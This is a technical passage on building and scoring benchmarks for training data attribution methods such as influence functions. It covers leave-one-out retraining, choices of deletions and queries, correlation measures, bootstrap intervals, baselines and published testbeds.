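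### Size, parameters and regularization

About 200 points is a reasonable default for a convex model. In least squares with 10 parameters, this gives an average leverage of 0.05, which is low enough that a few points can have much higher leverage. The influence function typically underestimates the exact leave-one-out effect by 5 percent, which is still easy to detect. This shortfall would be 20 percent with 50 points and 1 percent with 1,000, at which size the test would detect little except coding mistakes for typical points.

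With neural networks, randomness in training adds noise to leave-one-out effects. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers on training sets of several sizes. The leave-one-out effects became noisier as the training set grew, then less noisy once all the effects had become small. They attribute the initial increase in noise to the larger number of ways to divide the data into batches.

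The influence function's error depends on the ratio of parameters to points. In an unpenalized linear regression, doubling the parameters doubles the average leverage, and with it the typical error. This makes the sizes of effects harder to predict, but not necessarily their ranking. If every point had a leverage of 0.5, every estimate for a prediction would be exactly half the true effect, so the ranking would be perfect. A test of ranking therefore needs features that produce unequal leverages, such as a rare category or a few extreme values.

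A benchmark should include one neural network with fewer parameters than training points and one with more, because width can affect influence estimates in more than one way. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained networks on Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, and found that influence estimates agreed less well with retraining as the network got wider. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that widening a network reduced the error from linear extrapolation. That error is only one source of disagreement with retraining, whereas the correlation in the Iris experiment reflects all of them. A wider network can respond more linearly to a small change and still have more equally good minima in which retraining can end.

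A strong regularization penalty gives the objective a single minimum, speeds up convergence and lowers the leverage of every point. In the three-point example, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 14 halves the leverage of (3,6), so the influence function underestimates the exact effect by 32 percent instead of 64. The exact effect on $\theta$ shrinks only from −0.643 to −0.558.

The argument for weak penalties is that they are more realistic. Bae and colleagues object that earlier tests relied on strong penalties or on training to full convergence, which is not how people typically train networks. Too strong a penalty can also reduce the estimates' agreement with retraining. In a small image classifier, Basu and colleagues saw agreement begin to fall once the penalty coefficient exceeded 0.01. Using three or four penalties, each ten times the last, is safer than picking one. The weakest should still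 be strong enough for the solver to converge for every deletion.

### Queries and what to measure on them

The squared loss shows why some queries are harder than others. If the query's residual is $r_q$ and removing a point changes the prediction by $\delta$, the loss $\tfrac12 r_q^2$ changes by

$$-r_q\,\delta+\tfrac12\delta^2.$$

The influence function keeps only the first term. When $r_q$ is much larger than $\delta$, the estimate is close to the true change in loss. When the two are equal, the true change is $-\tfrac12\delta^2$ but the estimate is $-\delta^2$, twice as large, even if $\delta$ itself is predicted exactly. When $r_q$ is zero, the estimate is zero for every training point, although every removal that changes the prediction raises the loss.

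This may explain part of the spread in Yang and colleagues' scores. With noisy training data, reducing the standard deviation of the query noise from 1 to 0.1 lowered the influence function's score from 0.63 to 0.42. Less noisy queries have smaller residuals, so the squared term matters more. Their test also removed many points at once, which makes $\delta$ larger than removing a single point does.

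A benchmark should measure how removing a training example affects both the prediction (or the logit) and the loss. Effects on the prediction mainly test whether the estimator gets the change in the model right, while effects on the loss also test the linear approximation at the query. Researchers usually care about the loss, but a poor score on it alone does not show which approximation failed.

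Influence functions tend to look more accurate on queries with a high loss. For Iris, Basu and colleagues used only the query with the highest loss. When they tested LeNet, an early convolutional network, on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.83 for the highest-loss query but 0.28 for the median-loss query. A fair set consists mostly of randomly drawn queries, with results reported separately for different levels of loss.

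It is also worth adding a few queries that exactly copy a training point, a few close to the decision boundary, and a few far from all the training data. The copies separate estimators that predict the effect of removal from those that reward similarity. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that one would expect the original to be the most influential example for its copy, yet removing it may barely change the prediction if nearby examples of the same class already determine it. The paper treats this as a reason to reject leave-one-out effects as a gold standard, but if the aim is to predict what removal does, the small effect is the correct answer.

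Nguyen and colleagues note that Koh and Liang reported results for one query and a later paper for ten. Adding queries requires no refitting, so a small convex benchmark can easily use several hundred.

### Getting a useful spread of true effects

If all the true effects are about the same size, small estimation errors change their ranking and every estimator scores poorly. For ridge regression, *TICDA* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for tabular data, shows that a point's influence on its own loss equals its leverage multiplied by its squared residual. These two quantities control the spread of the effects, and a benchmark can raise each one separately.

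**Ordinary points** come from the same distribution as the queries and should make up most of the dataset. Some have almost no effect because the model already fits them. An estimator should give these points scores near zero.

Wrong labels raise the residual without changing the input. If a logistic regression gives a point's correct label a probability of 0.95, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit has size 0.05. Flipping the label raises this to about 0.95, which is 19 times as large. Most estimators should detect these points, so one that misses them probably has a bug.

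**High-leverage outliers** have inputs far from the others. If an outlier's target is also far from the trend, the influence function badly underestimates its effect, as with (3,6). If its target follows the trend, a model fit to the other points predicts it well, so removing it changes little. Including both kinds shows whether an estimator treats a point as influential just because its input is unusual.

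**Near-duplicates** have small individual effects because deleting one leaves the other in the training set. Adding a second copy of (3,6) to the three-point example shrinks the effect of deleting one copy from −0.643 to −0.140. In least squares, two identical points each have a leverage of at most one half, so duplicates are not the hardest case for the influence function. They are harder for estimators such as TracIn, which can credit both copies.

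A workable set of 200 points could contain 170 ordinary points, 10 with flipped labels, 5 outliers that follow the trend, 5 that do not, and 5 near-duplicate pairs. Each planted group is at most 5 percent of the data, so the fitted model still resembles one trained on ordinary points. Five outliers of each kind are too few to draw conclusions from, but 20 such datasets would provide 100 of each.

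Recent language-model benchmarks also control the composition of their data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so a model can learn each fact only from the documents that state it. It keeps the training procedure fixed and varies redundancy, distractors and the number of facts one at a time. Redundancy and distractors lowered attribution performance. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, plant interactions between 24 groups of training data. Some groups teach the same relation and can replace one another, while others teach different relations that a query needs together. This design is better suited to removing subsets than to single deletions, which miss much of what redundant groups contribute.

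Planted points can dominate the benchmark score. Suppose 190 ordinary points have effects with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimator's estimates for them have the same spread but are pure noise. The estimator is exactly right for the other 10 points, which are planted, half with effects of about +20 and half with effects of about −20. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation over all 200 points is then 0.95, mostly because of the 10 planted points, while the rank correlation, which mostly reflects the ordinary points, is only 0.14. Reporting the score for ordinary points separately from the score for each planted group avoids this problem.

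### Choosing which points to delete

With a convex model, the clear choice is to delete every training point in turn, so that no part of the dataset goes untested. Nguyen and colleagues did the same with small networks, using 150 training and 900 test images from three classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This gave them the effect of each training image on each test image, for 135,000 pairs in all.

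When retraining takes longer, researchers have to choose a sample of examples to delete. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 text sequences. They picked 50 sequences uniformly at random and fixed the list before computing any influence scores. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tests 50 random deletions from 512 sequences. Researchers should test every estimator on the same deletions and queries, as in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which compares methods on the same 100 groups of removed examples.

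The alternative is to delete the points that an estimator ranks highest, which yields large effects from few retrainings but doesn't test whether the estimator missed other influential points. Suppose deleting any one of 20 training points out of 200 changes a query's logit by 1, and deleting any of the rest hardly changes it. An estimator predicts 10 of the 20 effects correctly and gives the other 10 points scores near zero. Its top 20 then contains the 10 it predicted correctly and 10 with scores near zero. If deleting any of those last 10 hardly changes the logit, the correlation between estimated and actual effects is close to 1 on the top 20, but 0.69 on all 200 points.

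Testing only on A's top 20 points also biases the comparison against other estimators. Suppose estimator B identifies exactly the 10 points that A missed. The two are equally good on the full dataset, but on A's top 20, B's scores and its correlation are all near zero. A random sample of 50 points would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the points A missed.

Basu and colleagues showed that agreement between influence estimates and retraining depends on which training images are removed. Using a tenth of MNIST, they retrained without the 100 training images that had the highest influence scores for a query, and also without 100 images around the 30th percentile. The estimates agreed well with retraining for the top images but much less well for the others. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of effects in the second group, where the estimates could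 be just as accurate in absolute terms. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.995 when the effects have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 1.

Random samples contain few points with large effects and leave the score uncertain. If estimates and effects are unrelated, the rank correlation for one query has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ with $m$ deletions, or 0.23 for 20 deletions and 0.14 for 50. Averaging over many queries may help less than expected because all the queries share the same deletions. Li and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.397 with a 95 percent interval from 0.385 to 0.408, but they computed the interval by resampling queries, so it does not include the variation from randomly choosing the 50 sequences.

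A mixed design includes points likely to have large effects without favouring one estimator. It combines a random sample, chosen first, with the top 10 points from every estimator under test. The model is retrained without each point in turn, and every estimator is scored on all the points. The random sample gives the main score. The added points show whether predicted large effects are real, and whether one estimator finds influential points that another missed.

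### Testbeds and released retrainings

The table lists small testbeds from the literature. UCI is a public repository of datasets, and the WikiText datasets consist of Wikipedia articles.

| Data | Training examples | Model | Deletions | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression | 100, with 10 features | Linear regression | 5,000 random subsets | Synthetic points | Yang and colleagues |
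| Iris | 150 flowers in the full dataset | Small feed-forward networks | Most influential 16.6% | The highest-loss point | Basu and colleagues |
| UCI Cancer and Diabetes (classification), Concrete and Energy (regression) | Full datasets include 1,030 rows for Concrete and 768 for Energy | Logistic regression for classification, two-hidden-layer network for regression | 20 random points | Outputs on the training data | Bae and colleagues, 2022 |
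| Three-class MNIST | 150 images | Convolutional networks, vision transformer | All 150 | 900 images | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Subset of CIFAR-10 | 500 images | Same as above | All 500 | 500 images | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 10% of MNIST | About 6,000 images | Convolutional network with 2,600 parameters | Top 100, and 100 near the 30th percentile | High-loss images | Basu and colleagues |
| WikiText-103 | 1,024 sequences | GPT-2 small | 50 random sequences | 487 text blocks | Li and colleagues |
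| WikiText-2 | 512 sequences of 128 tokens | GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo-3-7B | 50 random sequences | 64 sequences | *dattri-LLM* |

On Iris, one can compute a small network's Hessian exactly, but a test of the 25 or so most influential points for one query covers very little of the dataset. Three-class MNIST is the most complete testbed for neural networks in the table. The WikiText sets are closer to current uses of attribution, but their 50 deletions cover only 5 to 10 percent of the training data.

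Two software libraries reduce the work of building a benchmark. The documentation page *Benchmark Functions* for dattri, an open-source attribution library, describes functions that retrain models and compute leave-one-out effects from a folder of saved models. dattri also provides ready-made combinations of models and datasets. *Bergson* (2026) describes a library that can validate scores against hundreds of retraining runs on random subsets. For models too large to retrain that often, the library includes a generator of synthetic facts.

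Using released retrainings also prevents anyone from choosing the deletions to suit a new estimator. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) takes its ground truth from 100 WikiText-2 retrainings that were already public through the attribution library Kronfluence. Each model was trained on half of the training data, so these runs can test predictions about subsets but do not give the effect of removing a single example.

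### Counting the fits

With $C$ conditions, $S$ seeds and $m$ deletions, a benchmark needs

$$C\times S\times(1+m)$$

fits, where the 1 is the model trained on all the data. A condition is one combination of dataset, model and settings. The number of queries does not appear in the formula.

In the convex case, the seed makes no difference, so $S=1$, and $m$ can equal $n$. For example, logistic regression with 200 points and 10 parameters, fitted with four penalties on each of 20 independently drawn datasets, gives 80 conditions and 80 × 201 = 16,080 fits. At about 100,000 operations per fit, the total is 1.6 billion operations, which efficient code can run in seconds on a laptop. Sampling deletions is therefore unnecessary, and spare computing time is better used on more datasets.

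For the neural case, Li and colleagues trained 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 models. Each run made three passes over 1,024 sequences in batches of 8, or 384 optimizer steps. If a run took one minute, the whole experiment would take 42.5 hours on one processor. Testing three penalty strengths would triple this to more than five days. Deleting each of the 1,024 sequences in turn under one condition would require 51,250 runs, or about 36 days.

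The same 2,550 runs could instead cover 254 deletions with 10 seeds each. Testing more deletions covers more of the dataset, but using more seeds measures each effect more precisely, so the right balance depends on how noisy the training is. Nguyen and colleagues put more of their runs into deletions, with ten runs for each of 151 training sets on three-class MNIST, or 1,510 in total, and 5,010 runs on the CIFAR-10 subset.

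### A graded series of tests

A single benchmark can show that an estimator fails without showing why. Bae and colleagues addressed this by placing a sequence of intermediate training objectives between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate, each differing from the one before in one respect. A series of models can serve the same purpose, using the same 200 points, deletions and queries for every model. The labels are −1 and +1 so that both regression and classification models can fit them.

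1. **Ridge regression, measured on the prediction.** The influence estimate must equal the exact effect multiplied by $1-h_i$. Any other result is a coding error.
2. **The same fits, measured on the squared loss.** The only new source of error is the curvature of the loss at the query.
3. **Logistic regression with a strong penalty, run to convergence.** The Hessian now changes with the parameters. Weakening the penalty in steps makes the extrapolation gradually harder.
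4. **The same regression, stopped early.** The optimizer takes a fixed number of full-batch steps from a fixed starting point, and the truth is the same run without the example. The gradient is no longer zero at the end, which violates an assumption of the influence function but not of unrolled differentiation.
5. **A network with one hidden layer of 5 units.** With 10 inputs it has 61 parameters, fewer than the number of training points. Training again uses full batches and a fixed starting point, this time until convergence. The objective may have several minima, so it begins to matter how one retrains.
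6. **The same network with 50 hidden units.** It has 601 parameters, three times as many as there are points, and the Hessian is likely to be singular without damping. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the extrapolation and solver errors but moved the estimate further from ordinary retraining, so this stage needs several damping values.
7. **Random starting points and small batches.** The benchmark now has to average over seeds.

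Random projections of the gradients and approximations of the curvature matrix, such as EK-FAC, are best tested alongside stages 5 and 6, where the full curvature matrix has at most 601 rows and is easy to invert for comparison.

Changing the model also changes the true effects, and a score may fall because the true effects have become more alike, even if the estimates are no worse. The results for each stage should therefore include the spread of the true effects as well as the score. After stage 7, three-class MNIST is a natural next step, since it is still feasible to test the deletion of every training example. The larger of Nguyen and colleagues' two convolutional networks has 620,362 parameters for 150 training images, or more than 4,000 per image.

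## Scoring the estimates against the true effects

A benchmark produces two tables, one of influence estimates and one of true leave-one-out effects. Both have a row for each deleted training point and a column for each query. An estimator can agree with the true effects by one measure and disagree by another, so the choice of measure should depend on what people will use the estimates for.

### Six measures of agreement

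For one query and $m$ deletions, let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the estimate for point $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the true effect. A bar denotes a mean over the deletions.

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the pairs come to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})^2\,\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}}.$$

Multiplying every estimate by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the true effects. This measure suits users who need relative sizes and can calibrate the scale separately.

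**Spearman correlation** applies the Pearson correlation formula to ranks instead of values. It equals 1 whenever the estimates and the true effects put the training examples in the same order, even if their sizes differ. It suits users who need to rank the whole training set, for example to discard the least useful tenth.

**Top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ examples with the largest true effects that are also among the $k$ with the largest estimates. It suits an audit in which someone reads only a few examples. Random scores have an average overlap of $k/m$, or 0.05 for the top 10 of 200.

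**Sign agreement** is the share of points for which the estimate and the true effect have the same sign. It matters when someone is deciding whether to keep or remove a point. If 80 percent of removals raise the query's loss, always predicting an increase is right 80 percent of the time, so sign agreement should be reported next to that baseline. Effects smaller than the solver's numerical error have no reliable sign and should not count.

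**Root-mean-square error** (RMSE) measures the error in the units of the effect itself:

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i)^2}.$$

It suits users who need to predict a size. A natural reference is the RMSE of an estimator that predicts zero for every point.

**The slope of true on predicted effects** is the average rise in the true effect when the estimate rises by 1:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)}{\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})^2}.$$

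A slope above 1 means the estimates vary too little. A slope below 1 does not always mean the estimator overestimates the size of the effects, because noise in the estimates pulls the slope towards zero. The slope also helps find mistakes in the code. A sign error makes it negative, and a missing factor of $1/n$ puts it near 0.005 for a training set of 200.

### An example in which the measures disagree

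The next table gives the true effects of eight deletions on one query's loss, in arbitrary units, with the predictions of four invented estimators.

| Deleted point | True effect | Compressed | One-hit | Shifted | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
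| 7 | −2 | −0.8 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | −3 | −1.2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Their scores are:

| Measure | Compressed | One-hit | Shifted | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Top-3 overlap | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | 8/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| RMSE | 6.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Slope | 5.0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Compressed estimator ranks every point correctly but predicts a tenth of the largest effect and 40 percent of each of the others. Its RMSE is 6.5, barely better than the 7.4 from predicting zero for every point. The influence function fails in the same way on the three-point regression. Koh and colleagues found this pattern on real data when they removed groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the training set. Across their datasets and measured quantities, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual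 effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the absolute and relative errors could be large. They also showed that the correlation need not be this high in general.

The One-hit estimator predicts the outlier exactly but is almost uninformative about the other points. Without point 1, its Pearson correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.04. It has a lower RMSE than Compressed because a single large error dominates the sum of squares. Top-3 overlap, in contrast, understates its performance. The three points it ranks highest have a combined true effect of 21, compared with 27 for the best possible three, so it captures 78 percent of the available effect with an overlap of one third. Reporting this captured share next to the overlap avoids penalizing an estimator for confusing points with nearly equal effects.

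Shifted adds 4 to every true effect. Its slope and both correlations are perfect, but three harmful points look helpful. An error in handling the penalty can cause such a shift. Close has only small errors and is the best choice for most purposes, but Spearman correlation places it below Compressed because Close swaps three pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

Machine translation researchers have met both problems when testing automatic quality scores against human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that the field's annual evaluation campaign first used Spearman correlation, which harshly penalized scores for ranking systems of nearly equal quality in a different order. In 2014 the campaign switched to Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to outliers. For English-to-German translation, one automatic score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human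 ratings across 22 systems, but removing two outlying systems reduced it to −0.01. An outlier can also hide agreement or reverse its sign. For English-to-Russian translation, removing one system changed the same score's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

Mathur and colleagues flag outliers with a rule that the outliers themselves hardly affect. It measures each value's distance from the median, takes the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.483. A value is an outlier if it lies more than 2.5 times this scaled median from the median of the values. In the table above, the scaled median is 3.7, and only point 1 is an outlier. They apply the rule only to the human ratings, and a benchmark should apply it only to the true effects. A point with an ordinary true effect and an extreme estimate reflects an estimator error and has to stay in the score. Points whose true effects are outliers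 are often the ones users most want to find, so it is sensible to report the correlation with and without them.

Plotting true against predicted effects reveals most of these failures at once. With equal scales and a reference line of slope 1, as in Koh and colleagues' figures, the plot shows order, size and outliers together. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) shows two neural networks for which the Spearman correlation has the same absolute value, about 0.85. The estimates follow the true changes in loss apart from their scale in one network, but differ considerably from them in the other. Epifano and colleagues conclude that Spearman correlation can mislead. It measures order, as it should, but their example is a good argument against reporting it alone.

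### Scoring each query separately

With $Q$ queries, the usual procedure is to compute a correlation $\rho_q$ over the deletions for each query and then average:

$$\bar\rho=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho_q.$$

Li and colleagues score leave-one-out effects this way, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the linear datamodeling score as the same kind of average. The average weights every query equally, and the estimates for different queries can be on different scales.

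Pooling all the pairs of deletions and queries into one correlation instead can show agreement that no query has. Suppose three deletions have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 on one query and 11, 12 and 13 on another. An estimator predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first query and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. It ranks the deletions backwards for both queries, so each correlation is −1. But pooling the six pairs gives a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.54. The pooled correlations are positive because the estimator correctly predicts larger effects on the second query, which doesn't help in choosing between training points. Effects can differ between queries like this when most of the deleted points help one query and hurt another.

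Pooling gives the most weight to queries with large effects, even if the effects average zero on every query. These are often high-loss queries, where influence functions tend to look more accurate.

A score that depends only on the query can test for this problem. Machine translation researchers use "sentinel" metrics, which use only part of the information needed to judge quality. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score, good or bad. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) reports that sentinels revealed possible unfairness in pooled scoring. The equivalent here is an estimator that predicts 2 for every deletion on the first query and 12 for every deletion on the second. Its pooled Pearson correlation is 0.99, higher than that of the estimator with the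 backwards rankings.

A query's correlation is undefined when either the estimates or the true effects are constant, because a constant has zero variance. Software often drops such queries from the average, and *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that this can reward bad scores. Rounding a translation metric's scores produced ties in the difficult groups, and dropping those groups raised the average. The same can happen with TRAK, which sets small influence scores to zero, if the scores of all the sampled deletions for a query fall below its cutoff. A fair rule is to count the correlation as zero when the estimates are constant but the true effects vary. If the true effects are constant, there is no ranking to test, and the query should be dropped for every estimator.

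Queries with the largest effects can also dominate an average of RMSE across queries. Dividing each query's RMSE by the RMSE of predicting zero, before averaging, prevents this.

Some uses of influence estimates, such as data cleaning, require identifying training points that are good or bad for the model overall. To test this, a benchmark should average each point's estimated and true effects over all the queries, then compute one correlation across points. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) distinguishes this kind of correlation from the average of within-input correlations. It does not test whether the estimator can explain an individual prediction.

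### Confidence intervals

Correlations computed from a few points are unstable. In one of Mathur and colleagues' examples, a common translation metric correlated perfectly with human ratings over the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 over the top four.

For a single query, the Fisher transformation gives an approximate 95 percent interval:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96\,c}{\sqrt{m-3}}\right),$$

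where $c=1$ for Pearson correlation and $c=\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$ for Spearman. With 40 deletions, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.22 to 0.70. With 20 deletions, values up to about 0.44 are compatible with a true correlation of zero. Even 200 deletions leave an interval from 0.39 to 0.60 around a correlation of 0.5.

The formula assumes normally distributed data, but leave-one-out effects often include a few very large values. It is also designed for a single correlation, and when Deutsch and colleagues applied it to an average of correlations over queries, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

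The bootstrap is more flexible. It draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. In a table of deletions and queries, there are three ways to draw the sample:

| What to resample | What the interval describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (columns) | Other queries, with the same deletions | The choice of deleted points |
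| Deleted points (rows) | Other deletions, with the same queries | The choice of queries |
| Both | Other deletions and other queries | The choice of training set, model and estimator settings |

None of the three intervals shows how far the scores would move if someone trained the models again with new random seeds.

The choice can greatly change the width of the interval. Li and colleagues resampled queries and got an interval only about 0.024 wide for their score of 0.397, whereas the Fisher interval for a single query with 50 deletions runs from 0.12 to 0.61. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two, and resampling the deletions as well would show where.

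Deutsch and colleagues compared the three kinds of resampling on summarization data, with summarization systems in place of deletions and documents in place of queries. They repeatedly split the systems and documents in half, computed a 95 percent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. For averages of within-document correlations, it did so 72 to 73 percent of the time when they resampled only the systems, 62 to 73 percent when they resampled only the documents, and 88 to 93 percent when they resampled both. Because the second half's correlation also has sampling error, an interval with the right width for the true correlation would contain the second half's correlation only about 83 percent of the time, if the errors were normal and the halves equally noisy. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, and resampling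 only one gives intervals that are too narrow.

Some rows or columns are correlated. Text blocks from the same article are likely to respond similarly to a deletion, and deleting either of two near-duplicate training points is likely to have similar effects. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring such correlations makes intervals too narrow and recommends resampling whole groups.

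The score from a convex benchmark depends on which training set was drawn, even when every point is deleted and the choice of deletions therefore adds no sampling error. The best remedy is to repeat the experiment on independently drawn datasets, such as the 20 suggested earlier, and report how the score varies.

Comparing two estimators requires an interval for the difference between their scores, computed from the same resampled rows and columns. Overlap between their separate intervals does not show that the estimators are equally good, because both scores tend to rise and fall with the same deletions. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The test puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, randomly swaps the two estimators' scores in each cell of the table, and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of swapped tables with a larger difference than the original.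 In their simulation, this test detected a deliberately weakened metric more often than a bootstrap test did.

### Baselines

A correlation of 0.4 means little until one knows what a trivial score achieves on the same data. Ridge regression suggests which trivial scores to try. For a squared loss, the influence estimate is

$$r_q\,r_i\,x_q^\top A^{-1}x_i,$$

where $r_q$ and $r_i$ are the residuals of the query and the training point. Within a query, $r_q$ is constant, so the ranking depends on how badly the model fits the training point and on how closely its input relates to the query. Simple baselines use one of these two ingredients.

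**Random scores** should have an average correlation of zero, so they help find errors in the scoring code. A better version shuffles the rows of the estimate table, keeping each row intact. The spread of the average correlation over 1,000 shuffles shows how well an unrelated estimator could do by luck. Unlike filling every cell with independent random numbers, shuffling whole rows accounts for all the queries sharing the same deletions.

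**The training example's own loss or gradient norm** does not depend on the query, so it ranks the training points the same way for every query. It can still score well when the data contain wrong labels, because removing a mislabelled point helps many queries. If an estimator scores 0.45 and this baseline scores 0.40, the estimator probably provides little information about individual queries. Losses and norms are never negative, so one should compare them with the absolute effects, or decide in advance which sign a high value predicts. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a similar baseline for image generators, an aesthetic score for each training image that does not depend on the generated image.

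**Similarity of inputs** ignores the training point's label and the model's errors. For classification, a stronger version makes the similarity positive when the labels match and negative otherwise. Li and colleagues tested a related baseline, similarity between a language model's internal representations, on a model with 7 billion parameters. A second language model rated the relevance of the retrieved examples from 1 to 5. Similarity scored 2.83, and LoGRA, an earlier gradient-based method, scored 2.49. Li and colleagues then trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured the gain in the probability of the query's target text. On this test, similarity scored 0.144 and LoGRA 0.546. The second test favours gradient-based methods, because gradients predict the effect of a single training step, but it shows that examples that look relevant can have little effect.

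The comparison should also include the gradient dot product, to test whether the inverse Hessian improves the estimate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that influence functions computed with the iterative method LiSSA have sometimes done worse than plain dot products in published comparisons.

### What to report

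Estimator settings should be reported in as much detail as the model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising the damping from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ tripled the linear datamodeling score of one version of the influence function. The best settings also differed between datasets. If one estimator is tuned and another uses default settings, the difference in their scores may therefore reflect only the tuning. Estimators should be tuned on different deletions and queries from those in the final test, and each should get a similar number of tuning attempts.

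Another person can judge a result if the report includes:

- the training set, model, penalty and stopping tolerance, and what stayed fixed when a point was removed;
- the measured quantity and the sign convention;
- the number of deletions and queries, how the researchers chose them, and whether they did so before computing any influence scores;
- the damping, projection size, checkpoints and other estimator settings, with the method for choosing them;
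- Pearson and Spearman correlations, top-$k$ overlap with the value of $k$, sign agreement with the share of positive effects, RMSE with the RMSE of predicting zero, and the slope;
- the spread of scores across queries, the number of undefined correlations and the results without outliers;
- the confidence interval and which rows or columns the bootstrap resampled;
- the baselines' scores on the same deletions and queries;
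- for neural networks, the number of seeds and which random choices the paired runs shared.

Li and colleagues report many of these items for their test. They give the direction of the scores and the damping rule, and explain that deleting an example shortened its batch from 8 to 7 without shifting later batches. *STRIDE* (2026), which introduces another attribution method, sets a useful precedent by reporting both Pearson and Spearman correlations.

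The two tables themselves are the most useful thing to publish. For 200 deletions and 500 queries, they contain 200,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes in double precision. With them, a reader can compute any other measure, draw the plots and add a new estimator without refitting any models.

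## How estimators perform when the true effects are exact

In tests on convex models, influence functions usually rank training examples in nearly the right order but underestimate the size of their effects. The shortfall grows with the ratio of parameters to training examples, and dividing each estimate by one minus the example's leverage removes most of it. Effects are harder to estimate for boosted trees, because deleting one example can change the model's structure.

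### Single removals from a digit classifier

Koh and Liang trained a ten-class logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The model had 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty of 0.01. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, computed every training image's influence on its loss, and kept the 500 images with the largest absolute scores. They then removed these one at a time, retraining the model each time, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. The two matched closely in both size and order, as they did for other test images.

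The design made good agreement likely. The leverages add up to at most the number of parameters, so they average at most 0.14, and the penalty lowers them further. The test image also had a high loss, where the loss curve is nearly straight. Testing only the images with the largest predicted effects could not reveal influential images that the estimator had missed.

The experiment also tested two ways of applying the inverse Hessian. In the first comparison, Koh and Liang solved the linear system exactly with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products. In the second, they used the stochastic method now known as LiSSA, which approximates the inverse by the series

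$$H^{-1}\approx I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$$

and estimates $H$ at each step from one random training image. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates, even though the 50,000 samples were fewer than the training images. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

### Removing groups of examples

Removing a large group changes the model much more than removing one example, so it is a harder test of a linear approximation. Koh and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to five datasets and removed 1,700 different groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data.

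| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 0.006 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.80 |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| MNIST | Recognize ten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.14 |
| CDR | Decide whether a text links a chemical to a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.014 |

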